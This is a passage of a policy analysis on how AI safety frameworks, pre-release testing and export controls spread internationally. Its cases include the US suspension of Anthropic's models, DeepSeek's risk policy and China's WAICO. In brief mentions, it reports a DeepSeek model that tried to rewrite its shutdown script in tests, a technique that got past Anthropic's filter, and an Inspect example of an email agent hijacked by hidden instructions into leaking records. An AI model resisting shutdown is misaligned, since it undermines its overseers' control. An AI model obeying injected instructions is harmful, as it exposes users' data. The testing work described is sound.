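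Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check the comparison fairly easily. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter contained no technical details. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter, which Bloomberg published, cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's Pentagon blacklisting. Customers abroad could not easily tell whether they had lost access because of a real danger or because of that dispute.

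It isn't clear that the government had the power to do this. Sending someone a model's weights probably counts as an export, but a Fable 5 user receives only answers. Harvard Law Review points out that the same bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. In November the bureau removed the Diffusion rule's control on model weights from its list, which no longer has a category specifically for them.

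The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance national-security capabilities, so that officials could test them before release.

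The suspension therefore produced both a safety practice and a commitment to an evaluation regime. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, users around the world got the new filter whether or not their governments had asked for it. This is the clearest case so far of an American safety practice spreading abroad with a product, and it spread because Anthropic still ran the model. But the US government had leverage because Anthropic is an American company, and it could have demanded the same filter if Anthropic had sold only to Americans. Lock-in among foreign customers had little to do with it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

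### Did customers leave for models nobody can switch off?

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, expects strict controls to push buyers towards other suppliers. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, his earlier examples include night-vision equipment, encryption and communications satellites. After the United States tightened its satellite rules in 1999, a European manufacturer began advertising satellites free of controlled American parts.

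Sellers of AI reacted in the same way within days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension and promoted it as a model that nobody could take away, declaring that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The following day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen. Sakana AI in Japan advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider all three announcements a response to Washington. That can be true only of the timing and the advertising, because training a large model takes longer than a few days.

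It is harder to show that customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, on which Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61 percent of usage among the top models. But Gordon reports that Chinese companies already had the four most-used models there in the week of the suspension, which began only on Friday evening. Price more likely explains most of their lead than the suspension does. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

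European companies seem to have reacted more cautiously than European officials. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the suspension a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. But Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most firms still chose their AI mainly for performance and value. Siemens and Renault use American, European and Chinese models side by side. This multihoming protects them against the loss of any one supplier while letting them keep the best American models. Europe's interest in independence predates the suspension, since the European Commission had published its plan for technological sovereignty nine days earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

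The evidence shows that the suspension gave customers a reason to move to downloaded weights and gave Z.ai a sales pitch, but it doesn't show how many did move. A good test would compare companies that were using Fable 5 on 12 June with similar companies that used other models, and see which group had moved more of its work to downloaded weights six months later. Any customer that replaced Fable 5 with its own copy of GLM-5.2 also gave up Anthropic's new filter, and neither the US government nor Z.ai can add a filter to a copy on someone else's computer.

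## How evaluation regimes and safety rules have spread so far

Since 2023, three safety norms have spread widely enough to trace: published safety frameworks, testing by outsiders before a model's release, and shared software for running the tests. Most of the companies and governments that adopted these norms seem to have had reasons other than following whoever sold them chips or models. This counts against the idea that rules follow the supplier.

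### From company policies to law

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them and says what it will do if a model has them. For example, a developer might promise stronger filters and better protection against theft before it releases a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both companies were partly imitating a competitor and partly responding to the British government, which had asked large developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

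The practice then spread abroad through diplomacy. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE, and Zhipu in China. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese laboratory MiniMax. But by the end of 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that tests models, had counted only 12 companies with published frameworks, and neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was among them.

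Since August 2025, the European Union has legally required frameworks for the most capable general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published a month earlier, describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. California passed a similar law in September 2025, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state.

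The EU's duties normally apply once a model's training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever make of chip was used. Cunningham estimates that LongCat-2.0, which Meituan trained on Chinese chips, is almost exactly at that threshold.

American companies therefore wrote the first version of this norm, and governments later turned it into law. The early adopters were mostly model developers, not customers of Anthropic or OpenAI, so buying from those companies can't explain much of the spread.

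### What Chinese laboratories have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments that a Chinese industry association had organised. Several of the promises, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour before release, resembled those made in Seoul. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a fuller framework in July 2025. The laboratory also applied the framework to Chinese and American models and reported that none had crossed a red line.

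DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the best models already available:

| Tier | The new model's ability | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Passes the ordinary safety tests |
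| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the best closed ones | Further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | A sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a recent test by Concordia AI, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

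One weakness of the tiers is that L1 has no fixed ceiling. Once another laboratory publishes a model that is very good at hacking, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one after only the ordinary tests. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Developers can therefore spread lower standards to each other as well as higher ones. DeepSeek's policy is also voluntary, and its committee consists mainly of the company's own staff, who may have to choose between safety and a commercial deadline.

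### Who tests a model before its release

METR's founders tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in March 2023. Britain and the United States announced government testing institutes that November. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute, now called CAISI, early access to their models. The two institutes then jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

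Britain sells neither leading AI chips nor leading models, so its role in evaluating AI is hard to explain by what it supplies. It had early political support, staff with security clearances and a government willing to pay for the work. American companies gave Britain, a customer, access to their unreleased models, much as Huawei had once paid for a British centre to inspect its telecoms equipment.

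In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes. China was not a member. In a joint exercise led by Singapore and Japan, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. This kind of cooperation spreads methods, but it gives no member the power to stop a release in another country.

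China has had a compulsory system since 2023, mainly to control content. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe one of its technical standards, TC260-003, which requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent of them contain "illegal and negative" information. Developers must also register their models before offering them to the public in China.

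These rules affect the weights that Chinese companies publish because they limit the data the models are trained on. But the testing regime doesn't extend to companies abroad that download the weights. A company in Jakarta that runs Qwen, for example, doesn't have to sample its own data or register with a Chinese regulator.

Open weights also let foreign institutes test a model without its developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. But CAISI tested them after DeepSeek had published the weights, so it could warn users about bad results but not prevent the release.

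### A free tool from Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute published Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and the desired results. The solver gives each task to the model and can let it use tools inside a sealed-off computer. The scorer marks what the model did.

To test whether an email agent can be hijacked, for example, a tester could use a dataset of messages with hidden instructions. The solver would have the agent read and answer the messages, and the scorer would check whether the agent had sent any private records to the attacker. The tester can repeat the test on another model by changing one setting.

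The American institute adapted a well-known hijacking test to Inspect, METR adopted Inspect for its own evaluations, and Anthropic built an auditing tool called Petri on it in 2025. Canada's Vector Institute helped Britain assemble a public collection of tests. None of these organizations had to buy anything British. Inspect has a network effect, because each new test written for it makes it more useful to other testers, but it is easy to leave. Singapore, for instance, cooperates closely with the British institute and also offers its own toolkit, Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese laboratory with a similar name.

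Inspect has spread with less help from law or diplomacy than the other two norms, perhaps because using it requires so little. It has no pass mark and doesn't determine what happens to a model that fails.

### Three buyers of foreign technology

Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia have all bought from one power while dealing with the other, so they are useful for checking whether countries adopt their supplier's rules.

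Singapore's national AI programme built earlier versions of its national model on American models from Google and Meta, then released one based on Qwen in late 2025. By then Singapore had joined the network of institutes and, in 2023, had matched its testing framework to guidance from the American standards agency NIST. It kept those partners after it adopted Qwen.

In the UAE, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi built the model K2 Think on Qwen's weights in 2025 and ran it on chips from Cerebras, an American company. A few months later, they based K2 Think's successor on the university's own model. G42 published a safety framework in February 2025 after consulting METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit.

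G42 is the best candidate for a company that adopted a safety practice because of its supplier. It signed the Seoul commitments about five weeks after Microsoft announced its investment in G42 and the two companies gave their governments assurances about responsible AI. Microsoft also signed the commitments. But the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute signed without a comparable deal, so G42 might have signed anyway.

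Malaysia's plan of May 2025, which it withdrew, was to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips and run a DeepSeek model on them. Two months later, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips. It changed its rules to suit its supplier, but the permits protected the chips from smugglers and did not address how models behave. The change also did not tie Malaysia to American diplomacy. By July 2026 the country was a founding member of China's new AI organisation, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

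| | Main chip supplier | Model supplier | Evaluation partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | United States | China for the recent national model, the United States for earlier ones | British, American, Japanese and other institutes |
| UAE | United States | China for K2 Think's base, then its own | American and French nonprofits, consulted by G42 |
| Malaysia | United States, after the Huawei plan fell through | China in the withdrawn plan | No established foreign partner, but a regional safety network is planned |

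The choice of model doesn't predict the evaluation partners in this table. Singapore is the most informative case because it changed models and kept the same partners. All three countries depend mainly on American chips, so the comparison can't show whether a country that bought Chinese chips would choose Chinese testers, and Huawei has exported too few chips for anyone to test this.

Three countries over about three years also provide very little evidence, and none of them chose its suppliers at random. American pressure helped to end Malaysia's plan. A headline carried by MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) links a relaxation of chip curbs on the UAE to its support in the Iran conflict. If a government buys American chips because it is already close to Washington, it may prefer American tests for the same reason, and the relationship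 would then explain both choices.

### China's new organisation

The best case for influence through supply is China's effort to combine free models, training and a new institution. According to Fudan University, Xi Jinping told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 that he hoped a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would help countries cooperate on "governance rules and technological standards". Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

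Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also created for developing countries. The bank's main attraction was money, and WAICO's is access to models. Chatham House also thinks that China's attempt to lead on governance would gain little support without its impressive models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference. China has also outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union. Officials who learn to regulate AI on Chinese courses could well bring home Chinese ideas about what a regulator should do. Zhang and Xu mean this sort of gradual influence when they write of technology carrying rules.

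But WAICO can't withhold Kimi K3 the way a bank can refuse the next loan to a country that ignores its conditions. Anyone can download the model, including governments that never joined WAICO. Free weights may earn China goodwill, but China can't use them to reward countries for following its rules.

WAICO's powers also appear modest. Its functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states. But *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, said membership would not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development and would leave it free to cooperate with others. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation had 38 founding members by November, but that China was the first to approve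 the agreement and WAICO was still preparing for full operations. It does not appear to have issued any standards.

Smaller agreements may be better evidence. Wong and Fedasiuk report that China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is having its technical standards translated as a reference for Southeast Asia. They expect poorer governments to copy Chinese rules for convenience, because their equipment came from Huawei and Chinese consultants already advise their ministries. American developers would then have to build a separate version for each such market, censor their models, or stay out of those markets, while Chinese models would already comply.

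Supplying technology could plausibly spread rules this way, and the possibility deserves more attention than WAICO's membership list. So far, however, the evidence consists of announcements. Wong and Fedasiuk don't show that Laos or Cambodia has adopted anything like TC260-003, or that Chinese equipment was the reason for the agreements. Both governments were close to China long before it exported language models. Lu and Winter-Levy also point out that Chinese lenders rarely demand reforms in return, so a government that copies Chinese rules probably does so by choice.

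The American programme has achieved even less. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC* that 78 companies had applied to the AI Exports Program by July, but many of the largest AI companies doubted it would increase their foreign sales. Executives also said that the suspension of Fable 5 had weakened the programme's pitch to foreign buyers.

### If Beijing stops giving away its best models

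China's offer depends on laboratories continuing to publish strong models, and Chinese experts have been discussing how to limit what is published. Cheung and Wang recount that at a roundtable held by a Chinese court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to file paperwork for general-purpose technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology that affects national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

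In his Shanghai speech, Xi left room for such limits by calling for openness but also for AI to remain secure and controllable (Webster, 2026). In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies would have to register before exporting them. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". These are legal categories for information that the state considers sensitive, so these draft rules protect Chinese secrets more than they protect foreign users. According to the same account, most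 AI technology would remain free to export, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. If Beijing applied the draft strictly, the best Chinese models would reach the world mainly as online services. That would give China more control over each foreign user, but many might leave, since companies such as Airbnb chose Chinese models they could run themselves.

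Laboratories themselves have begun to restrict some of what they release. In December, MiniMax said it had restricted certain abilities in the public version of its M4 model and would offer them only to approved Chinese research institutions (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The company had found that M4 could break some published encryption schemes and attack MiniMax's own systems. Foreign users get the restricted model whether or not their own governments have rules about AI models' hacking abilities.

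### The Brussels effect

In the main rival to the lock-in account, a country gains influence by having many customers, even if it makes neither chips nor models. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the way the EU sets rules for the world without negotiating them. A company must follow European rules to sell in Europe, and it applies them worldwide if that costs less than making two versions of its product. Other governments may then copy the law, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply.

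The effect should be strong for rules about a whole model and weak for rules a company can follow in one market alone. Suppose the EU requires tests that cost $5 million per model, and training a separate European model would cost $100 million. The developer will test the model it sells everywhere, so customers in Brazil benefit too. But if the EU requires a label on each answer, the developer can add it only for European users, much as phone makers supported WAPI only for Chinese customers.

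DeepSeek's new policy may be the most striking evidence for the effect in AI. Its title refers to "systemic risk", the EU law's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Its four risk areas are almost identical to the four that the EU's code lists for developers to assess, but the EU includes radiological and nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones. The policy appeared four months after the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers. None of this proves that DeepSeek was trying to satisfy the EU, because it also drew on the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework and may simply have borrowed a convenient list. But DeepSeek doesn't depend on European chips or models, so they can't explain the resemblance.

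Some laws fit the same pattern. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on high-impact uses, as the EU's does. According to EconoTimes, Australia plans six safety duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there and a regulator that could impose large penalties. Australia's market is much smaller than the EU's, so its plan will show how well this approach works without hundreds of millions of customers.

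There is also good evidence against the effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the EU's law required them, so the law can't have caused them. At most it made them harder to abandon. Companies can also respond to a strict rule by delaying or withholding a product in Europe and releasing it unchanged elsewhere. Wong and Fedasiuk cite Apple, which delayed several AI features in Europe, and Meta, which held back Llama models there. The licence for Huawei's openPangu reportedly bars use in the EU.

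The two kinds of response suggest that companies' compliance depends more on how much a rule disrupts their business than on the size of the market alone. OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks they could publish, so signing the EU's code required little extra work. Apple has a reason to delay because changing how its phones work with other companies' devices can affect its whole business. This means the EU will find it easier to spread AI safety requirements for documents and tests than limits on what a model may do.

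Agreements without a market or a law behind them have attracted fewer signatures lately. On 9 November 2026, France persuaded five other countries (Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, to join it in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, starting from earlier efforts such as the Seoul commitments. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text sets no shared limits on risk.

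So the two countries that supply most of the world's AI chips and models stayed out, while three of the largest American suppliers of AI signed without their government. The US government preferred a looser arrangement. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes a "morally binding" accord between AI companies in September. Google, which had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code, could ignore the Paris Call without legal penalty, but ignoring the EU's AI Act could bring a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.
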